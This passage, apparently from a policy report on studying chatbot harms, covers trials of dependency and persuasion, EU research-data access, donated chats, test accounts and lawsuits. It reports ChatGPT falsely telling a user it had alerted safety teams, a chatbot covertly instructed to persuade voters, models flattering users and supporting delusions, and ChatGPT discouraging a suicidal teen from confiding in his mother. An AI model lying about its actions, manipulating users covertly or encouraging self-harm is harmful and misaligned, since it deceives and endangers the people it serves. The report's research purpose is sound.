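Reviewing serious cases takes staff, however, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Users who ask for help themselves may not reach anyone either. Fortune (2025) reports that a man named Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT. When he realised this and wanted to report it, ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had alerted OpenAI's safety teams. It could not do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full chat history. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional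 spirals*, Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team directly and got several automated messages before he reached a person. If a provider makes its classifiers more sensitive without hiring more reviewers, people like Brooks may wait even longer.

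## Experiments that compare groups of users

A count of dependent users doesn't show whether the chatbot made them dependent. Jonas's three hours a night with a chatbot may have done him little harm if he would otherwise have watched television alone, but probably a great deal if he would have joined a football club.

Researchers can't find out how Jonas would have fared without the chatbot, so they compare groups. They look at how a few thousand similar people fared without it, or with a different version. If the groups were alike to begin with, the average difference between them is the chatbot's effect. That average can be close to zero even when a chatbot helps most people a little and harms a few badly.

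### Ways of making the comparison

The most reliable method is random assignment, in which a computer randomly gives each user version A or version B. With enough users, the two groups will be similar in age, loneliness, politics and traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them must come from the versions or from chance. Researchers should compare everyone they assigned, including people who barely used the chatbot, because those who chose to use it heavily probably differed from the start. A trial of two versions doesn't measure the effect of chatbots in general, because it would find no difference if both versions made people equally lonely.

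Another method is to ask a random group of existing users to give up chatbots for a while. This is useful now that most people have tried one. But the people who would find it hardest to stop may not agree to do so, and stopping may not fully undo the effects of having started.

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly without assigning them to a treatment. It can run for a year and show whether loneliness or heavy use came first, though a third factor, such as a divorce, may have caused both. People also drop out. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the answers of people who may have left because their lives had become worse or better.

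The weakest comparison is between users before and after a model update. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement on a ChatGPT forum became much more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The new model may have caused this, but the forum's membership and people's willingness to discuss the subject may also have changed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats OpenAI's abrupt replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as a natural experiment, but it covers only the first 48 hours, which is too short to learn whether anyone was better off. A provider could turn any update into a proper trial by giving the new model to a random half of its users a month early.

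### Open argument and hidden argument

Trials in which a chatbot openly argues a case find large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

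The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. The models' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

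In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a referendum, where an opinion only has to last until polling day.

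These participants had agreed to discuss politics, and the discussion typically lasted 14 minutes. Marta, by contrast, spent six weeks asking a chatbot about her city's tram referendum without knowing that it was biased toward one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in three US states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

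For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The instructions told it to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

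Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The 1-point estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which includes effects large enough to decide a close referendum. The result on the full opinion scale is more precise, but the lower end of its interval is about zero.

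The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely delivered the hidden message. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. The message was also a weak form of persuasion, a sentence or two in a conversation about household budgets, and it moved the people who received it by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations.

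Marta's case differs because she repeatedly raises the tram herself. A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to her situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slant has a considerably larger effect when users ask about the subject, though opinions about social media may be easier to shift than opinions about a tram line that will pass somebody's house.

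The trial may also understate what a determined company could do. The instructions were mild, nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. Even so, people in the hidden-argument group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose more users.

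### Trials of attachment and loneliness

The best-known dependency trial accompanied OpenAI's study of heavy voice users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

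People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may have talked more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate the chatbot's effect from those of holidays or the season.

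The trial randomly assigned people to different versions. Among people who talked for similar lengths of time, those with a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. But the voice versions also led people to talk for longer, so comparing people with equal time undoes some of the randomisation. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, far less than Jonas's three hours.

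Later trials changed the chatbot's personality more deliberately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They created five versions, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that strongly encouraged a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned them to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks.

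The warmer versions increased attachment. People felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in future AI companionship. The warm versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and most people liked the warmest one less. A provider could therefore remove the warmest behaviour and still leave the version that produces the most attachment.

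Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. The pattern is an early warning sign and doesn't mean that one in 23 became dependent in the sense of losing sleep or friends.

Talking to a flattering chatbot may make people less satisfied with their social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. After three weeks of regular conversations about personal matters, those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for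 those with the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

The withdrawal method gave a more surprising result. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Some had asked colleagues or relatives questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. The group's mood and general well-being did not change.

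This is useful evidence that practical use can displace human company, but the effect is small and fairly uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times as large as the one they found. More people dropped out of the one-day group, which could bias the comparison, although correcting for this gave similar results. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so someone like Jonas might not have taken part.

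### Why the loneliness studies disagree

Other experiments find that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reaches this conclusion about companion apps. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* describes a study in which people who followed a programme of conversations with the companion app Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. But the programme included psychological assessments as well as deep conversations, while the control group attended health education events, so the difference is hard to attribute to the chatbot alone.

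Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot may well be better than an evening alone but worse than a friend, so a regulator deciding whether one harms a user has to know which it replaces.

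A conversation can also have different effects over time, cheering somebody up tonight but making them less likely to call their sister next month. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse relationship, in which people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more. They urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

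The evidence on habit is also mixed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either chatting with a companion bot or playing word games. Afterwards, 40 of 65 people continued with the word games, but only 14 of 65 with the bot. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no adequate proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction.

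We would expect an average effect near zero if most people are fine and a few are not. People who volunteer for a trial and talk for ten minutes a day are mostly fine. Most of the dependency trials that assigned people to different chatbots or took AI away from them lasted two to four weeks, and after four weeks Jonas had only just begun to look forward to his evening chats.

### How many people a trial needs

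Small effects require large trials. Suppose researchers measure opinion on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and want to detect a shift of 1 point. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800

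If the researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand, they can subtract much of the variation unrelated to the chatbot. When earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls to 36% of its original size (1 − 0.8²), or about 3,500 people.

The table adds cases that are harder to detect. Its last two rows start from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with heightened emotional attachment. The last row uses the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

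| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1-point shift in opinion on a 100-point scale | 9,800 |
| Same shift, adjusting for earlier opinions | 3,500 |
| 1-percentage-point shift in an evenly divided vote | 39,000 |
| Doubling of dependent users from 0.15% to 0.30% | 16,000 |
| Same doubling, measured with an imperfect classifier | 104,000 |

The classifier's errors mean the trial needs more users, but they distort its result less than they would a prevalence estimate. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces far more false flags than there are dependent users. It raises the flag rate equally in both groups, though, so the difference between them is still meaningful. The comparison fails if one version's writing style confuses the classifier, so an auditor should check a sample of flags from each group.

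None of the outside trials described above had 3,500 people in each group. Velez and colleagues partly made up for this by measuring opinions six times before the treatment. A provider has enough users for larger trials, since two groups of 9,800 would together have been about one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. An ordinary product test, in which a company gives two versions of a feature to different users, can easily be that large.

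Product tests usually measure what software records automatically, such as clicks, hours and renewals. To learn about beliefs or loneliness, the provider would have to send surveys, which most people ignore. If one person in 20 replied, it would have to invite about 400,000 people to get 19,600 replies, which is feasible for ChatGPT. It would also have to check that the version people used didn't affect whether they replied, since people who have come to dislike a chatbot may not answer a survey about it.

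### Who could require a trial

The DSA does not explicitly require randomised trials, so a regulator would have to derive that duty from its general rules on risk. Article 35 is probably the best basis. It lists "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems" among the possible measures and requires measures to be effective, which a provider can hardly show without a comparison group.

If OpenAI had no good evidence that its break reminders worked, an auditor could recommend a trial but probably not require one. OpenAI could refuse as long as it gave its reasons.

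The European Commission has more power. It could describe suitable trials in guidelines, or close a case in return for a provider's binding promise to run one. A modest trial would require a provider to withhold any feature likely to increase attachment, such as a longer memory or a more lifelike voice, from a random 1% of users for six months, and to compare those users with everyone else. The Commission's power over plain chat again depends on whether ChatGPT's designation covers it.

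Vetted researchers can request data under Article 40 but cannot decide which users get which version. They could ask for the results of trials a company has already run, or for records of a staged release, in which some users happened to get a new model first. But if the law only gave access to existing trials, a company could avoid embarrassment by not running any that measure harm.

Anyone who requires a company to run a trial should also require it to register its plan beforehand. A provider that measures 30 outcomes will probably find a favorable one by chance. Velez and colleagues registered their analyses before collecting any outcomes and listed six departures from the plan, including the features they added halfway through to create more openings, so readers can judge how much those changes matter.

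### Consent and exposure to harm

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether their friends' emotional posts affected their own. The effects were tiny. When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked the users for consent.

Companies have a good argument for running experiments that compare versions they already intend to release. Giving everyone a warmer model at once exposes far more people than a trial would, and the provider learns less. Defenders of these experiments also often point out that technology companies test products constantly and that few users object to a different button. These arguments don't justify creating a version that researchers expect to be harmful and giving it to people without telling them, because those people would not otherwise have used it.

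Trials of safeguards raise the fewest objections. If nobody knows whether a new break reminder works, giving it to half the users first deprives the others of very little. The provider should decide before the trial how bad the results must be to end it. It should also end the trial if the reminder works so well that withholding it becomes unfair.

Trials that deliberately increase a risk need consent and supervision. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and ethics approval before assigning people to versions designed to build relationships, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. But people in distress may be the least able to give meaningful consent, and excluding them makes the trial safer but less informative about the users who matter most. To study these users, researchers may have to rely on panels and on trials that add protection. Taking the chatbot away can also be harmful,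 since a lonely person may depend on it for support.

Getting consent is difficult in persuasion research because a warning changes the result. If Marta knew that her chatbot would argue against the tram, she would read its answers differently. Velez and colleagues told participants only that they might encounter persuasive information, which seems a fair compromise for a policy that was not on the ballot but would be much harder to defend before a real vote. A provider that finds its answers about the tram are slanted should correct them for everybody at once, even though leaving half the voters with the slanted version would be the best way to measure its effect.

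## Outside researchers: data access, donated chats and test accounts

The trials described so far mostly ran on chatbots that researchers had built or configured for the purpose, and the largest studies of real conversations came from the companies. Outsiders who want to study a chatbot as people use it can demand data from the provider, ask users to donate their chats, or open accounts and pose as users.

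### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two rights against designated services, and both will cover ChatGPT from January 2027.

Under Article 40(12), a provider must let researchers use data publicly accessible in its interface to study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers don't need a regulator's approval, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that people working for nonprofits qualify. This right is valuable on a social network, where posts, comments and like counts are public and a program can collect millions of them. On ChatGPT it covers little more than shared links and custom GPT listings. Jonas, who came to spend three hours a night talking to a chatbot, has never shared a conversation, so the public data would reveal nothing about him.

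Researchers could try a bolder reading of Article 40(12), arguing that ChatGPT's answers are as accessible to the public as a page of search results, since anyone can ask it about a tram referendum. If a court agreed, the article might protect researchers who send large numbers of automated questions, even where a provider's terms forbid it. But an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so a provider would probably object that the article covers only data already on display.

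Article 40(4) goes further by entitling vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved, to internal data for studying systemic risks and the measures against them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its examples of data researchers might request include individual users' engagement histories, data used for personalisation, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a feature. A vetted researcher could therefore ask OpenAI for the results of any test of how a warmer model affected hours of use. The examples don't include chatbot conversations, but the list is open-ended.

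### From application to secure access

Suppose a psychologist at a German university wants to know whether long night-time conversations become more common after ChatGPT updates. She applies for the data through an online portal, either to the German regulator or to Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator makes the decision in either case, because OpenAI is established in Ireland.

A researcher requesting data must show that she belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, and promise to publish her results free of charge. She must also describe the data she wants, explain why the project needs it, and say how she will protect it.

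If the regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access. OpenAI can ask for changes on only two grounds. One is that it doesn't have the data, which could easily be true of a chatbot provider that deletes old conversations. The other is that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The regulator then considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether stricter conditions would prevent it. Commercial concerns can justify tighter security but don't automatically justify a refusal.

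If OpenAI still disagrees, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Provider asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Provider asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days |
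| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the psychologist would wait nearly eight months. OpenAI might have replaced the model by then, but she could still study the old one if the company had kept the records.

For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system run by the provider or a third party in which researchers analyse data without taking it away. The operator must record who opens which data and supply enough computing power for the project. The provider should also hand over documentation such as changelogs, which the psychologist would need to match changes in use to changes in the model.

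### The first requests

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, tried to use Article 40(4) on 17 February 2024, the day it was supposed to take effect. Its request concerned chatbots and the coming European Parliament elections. But the detailed rules were not ready, and researchers had to wait another 20 months, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

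When the rules finally took effect in October 2025, AlgorithmWatch filed a new request with the German regulator within the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine described AlgorithmWatch as already using its access. This suggests that the request succeeded, but Google may not have supplied the figures.

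This request is fairly easy to meet because totals are enough. A researcher interested in Jonas would need records of individual people over several months, and probably some of what they wrote.

The Weizenbaum Institute points out that researchers must also request specific data without knowing what a company collects. Providers have to publish a catalogue of their data, but it need not be complete. Outsiders know about OpenAI's classifiers for pet names and loneliness, for instance, because the company chose to publish a paper about them. The institute also notes that the Irish regulator does much of the vetting, since most of the very large platforms are based in Ireland.

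*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reviewed what 19 designated services offered researchers up to the end of 2024 and found few formal arrangements. X closed its academic programme in 2023 and announced a replacement in January 2024, but had given no launch date by December. The review covers a period before the new procedure existed, so it mainly shows how little companies offered when nobody could easily compel them.

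### What a lawful request for chat logs would look like

Data-protection law does not rule out a request for private conversations. Under the 2025 regulation, a provider that receives a reasoned request has a legal obligation to share the data, and that obligation gives the provider a legal basis for sharing it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The researchers need their own legal basis, either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. Chats often reveal a person's health, religion or politics, and the researchers need an additional ground, such as scientific research, to use that information.

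None of these grounds is consent, so a request could include Jonas's chats without anyone asking him. This helps the science, because researchers wouldn't be limited to volunteers. But if Jonas learned that strangers had read his conversations, he might not care that they had a legal basis. The conversations are also partly about his sister, who may never have used the chatbot.

The regulator therefore has to decide whether the data is necessary and proportionate. A request for every conversation in Ireland in March would surely fail, but a request in stages would have a better chance. The psychologist could first ask for data on 100,000 randomly chosen adults: their daily minutes of use, the time of their last message each night, the model version and any labels from the provider's classifiers. She would receive no text or names. If night-time use rose after an update, she could then ask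 to read a few hundred conversations in the secure environment, including some from people whose use hadn't changed, to check the labels and see how the replies differed.

If ChatGPT's designation does not cover plain chat, this route could narrow to conversations that involved a web search. Even a broad request would yield only what the company had recorded, so Jonas's logs would show when he stopped typing but not whether he slept.

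### Donated chats

Users can also bypass the provider by giving researchers their own chats. ChatGPT's built-in export feature produces a complete history with the time of each message. In one such project, described in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), participants downloaded their histories, and a program on their own computers removed details such as names and email addresses before they uploaded the files. The researchers paid them in line with the local minimum wage.

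*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used data from the same group of participants, covering 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories ran until February 2026, and some went back to December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Donated chats are well suited to studying changes over long periods. Anthropic's researchers could look only at single transcripts when they studied weakened judgement, whereas Jonas's export would show his evening chats getting longer over four months and what the chatbot wrote during that time. Researchers could also ask him about his sleep and his sister.

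In the EU, people can donate their chats even if the company offers no convenient export button, because the GDPR gives them a right to access the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers guided 300 people through requesting their data under this right. Participants had to donate their conversations and could choose to add other files, such as their ratings of ChatGPT's answers. They then completed a survey about how they used chatbots.

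The weakness of donated chats is that most people don't volunteer them. In the project behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of the 2,884 eligible regular ChatGPT users completed the study and donated their histories. A follow-up that summer, which also required records of donors' paid online work, obtained 425 histories. All of these donors already did online tasks for money, as did the donors in the four-country project.

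People in trouble may be especially unlikely to donate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats with other participants who did not. Those who had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single were more likely to donate. The most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. A sample like this could contain too many unhappy people and too few heavy users, and Jonas is an unhappy heavy user.

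The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are dependent on a chatbot. If a quarter of the other users donate their histories but only a tenth of the dependent ones do, researchers receive 2,485 histories, 10 of them from dependent users, and estimate a rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. The bias could also go the other way if people who felt a chatbot had harmed them were eager to share the evidence.

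*The Rise of AI Companions* used a statistical method called a Heckman selection model to adjust for the differences between donors and other participants. The method can also adjust for differences nobody measured, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to check. Providers could help by publishing how use is distributed across all their users, so that researchers could give more weight to the kinds of users who rarely donate.

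### Test accounts and elections

Test accounts avoid the privacy problem because the user is invented. Researchers write the questions, send them to a chatbot and record the answers, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did when it posed as a 13-year-old girl.

Stanusch and colleagues tested how three chatbots handled questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They looked for a safeguard, separate from the model, that blocks the answer and shows a standard refusal. For Microsoft's Copilot, they wrote 100 questions in English, translated them into nine other languages and asked each version twice, making 2,000 queries.

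Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. For the American election, the rates ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. In a smaller manual test, Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the questions, while ChatGPT answered most of them and at one point wrongly stated that no EU country has compulsory voting.

Stanusch and colleagues consider strict blocking the safer policy for elections, but their rates measure how often the chatbots refused, not how often they were wrong. A Greek voter who got a correct answer about polling hours was better served than an English speaker who got a refusal. Still, no sensible policy would protect voters in one EU language but not another, and a user who asks in only one language couldn't discover the difference.

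When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They had come across the change by chance. To detect such changes, a regulator would need to run the same questions every week or so.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test, in which the firm Dewey Digital questioned seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters were typing. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example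 into missing a deadline.

A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. States United's *AI and Elections*, a separate study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found incomplete and inconsistent answers, although accuracy was improving.

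### The developer interface and the product

Anthropic objected to the result for Claude, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). The testers replied that they had got comparable results on the web version.

A developer interface, or API, lets other companies' software send text directly to a model. Researchers like it because a short program can ask thousands of questions overnight. But ordinary users reach the model through an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and memories of earlier conversations. Researchers who use the API may therefore be testing a different system from the one the public uses.

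Models can behave very differently in the app and through the developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, both in the ChatGPT app and through the developer interface. OpenAI offered the developer-interface versions specifically so that developers could evaluate how ChatGPT behaves. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the developer interface, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the model behaved worse in the app.

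Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent the same questions to the apps and the developer interface within seconds of each other, using a fresh browser each time, with memory switched off and web search disabled or discouraged. Answers from the developer interface were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers from the apps. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Copying what had leaked of the apps' hidden instructions didn't reliably close the gap. The researchers could not be sure that the apps and the developer interface used exactly the same version of each model, so the cause remains uncertain.

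*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT relied mostly on editorial and review sites in the app but drew more on manufacturers and brands when accessed through the developer interface. An auditor checking whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's advice could easily reach the wrong conclusion by testing the developer interface instead of the app.

Anthropic's objection was therefore reasonable, though the average gap that Wang and colleagues found would have made the developer interface look better than the app. The testers were also right to respond by repeating questions on the web version, but how convincing this is depends on how many they repeated and whether they did so at the same time. The same caution applies to the Oversight Board's study of political criticism, which also used developer interfaces.

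Testing the app itself is slow. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy messages into ChatGPT by hand, and Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to stay within the providers' limits. At that rate, imitating 1,000 voters who, like Marta, ask a chatbot about a tram referendum would take almost 17 days of continuous running if each voter sent 20 messages. A provider could solve this by giving approved researchers automated access to the app itself, and a regulator could ask providers to do so.

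### The limits of an invented user

Test accounts provide good evidence of how a chatbot responds to a particular input. Researchers can change one detail, such as whether a fictional voter mentions her rent, and see whether the answers change. They cannot learn from these tests how many real users mention their rent, or what those users do after reading the reply.

Long conversations are harder to test because someone has to play the user. Kirgis and colleagues gave this role to another language model, Kimi K2, and instructed it to act as a person searching for meaning. Real people may get bored, change the subject or leave. If the simulated user accepts a strange idea slightly too readily early on, the chatbot responds to that, and the conversation can drift increasingly far from one a real person would have. Such a test can still show that one model is safer than another when both face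 the same simulated user, but it is poor evidence of how often real conversations go wrong.

Twenty messages in one sitting are also very different from four months of evening conversations. Kirgis and colleagues sensibly used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test wouldn't affect the next, but this meant the chatbot couldn't remember earlier conversations. Jonas's attachment grew partly because his chatbot remembered his day. The results might not last either. When the researchers retested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

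Researchers could make the tests more realistic by taking the first three months of a real user's donated chat history and seeing how each new model continues it. They could also keep a test account with memory switched on and use it to write to the chatbot every evening for four months. By the end, they would know whether the chatbot ever suggested calling a neglected sister, but they wouldn't know whether a real user would have followed the suggestion.

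## Lawsuits, complaints and incident reports

The best-known cases of harm to chatbot users came to light because relatives took the chats to lawyers and journalists, or because doctors spoke publicly about them. In 2025, for example, the San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata said he had seen a dozen people in hospital who had lost touch with reality after heavy chatbot use.

Two American lawsuits show how this happens. In both, the parents learned what the chatbot had written only after their child had died.

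### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using the companion app Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health declined severely soon afterwards, according to allegations summarised in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. His parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

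In the chat logs, he treated one character, modelled on a queen in the series *Game of Thrones*, as a lover and told it about his suicidal thoughts. Moments before his death, he told it he would "come home right now", according to the complaint (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). His mother told a US Senate committee that the app had no way of protecting him or alerting an adult, and that the company had kept his last messages from her, calling them trade secrets (Garcia, 2025).

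Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She alleged that her son had become addicted to the app and that its design made characters pass for real people. The companies replied that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

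On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive it. She also held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

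That distinction helps with claims about dependency, because a plaintiff can challenge an app's design without asking a court to judge any particular message. It would do little for Marta, who asked a chatbot about a tram referendum, because a slanted account of a tram line is plainly an idea or expression.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

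Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a $10 million bid for the app and users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking users again, so the buyer may get access to chats that a mother had to sue to read.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and in March he told it that nobody else knew he had tried to kill himself. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices.

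The *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes the chats at length. In them, ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources and suggested he get help. It also discussed methods with him, advised him against opening up to his mother and offered to help him write a note.

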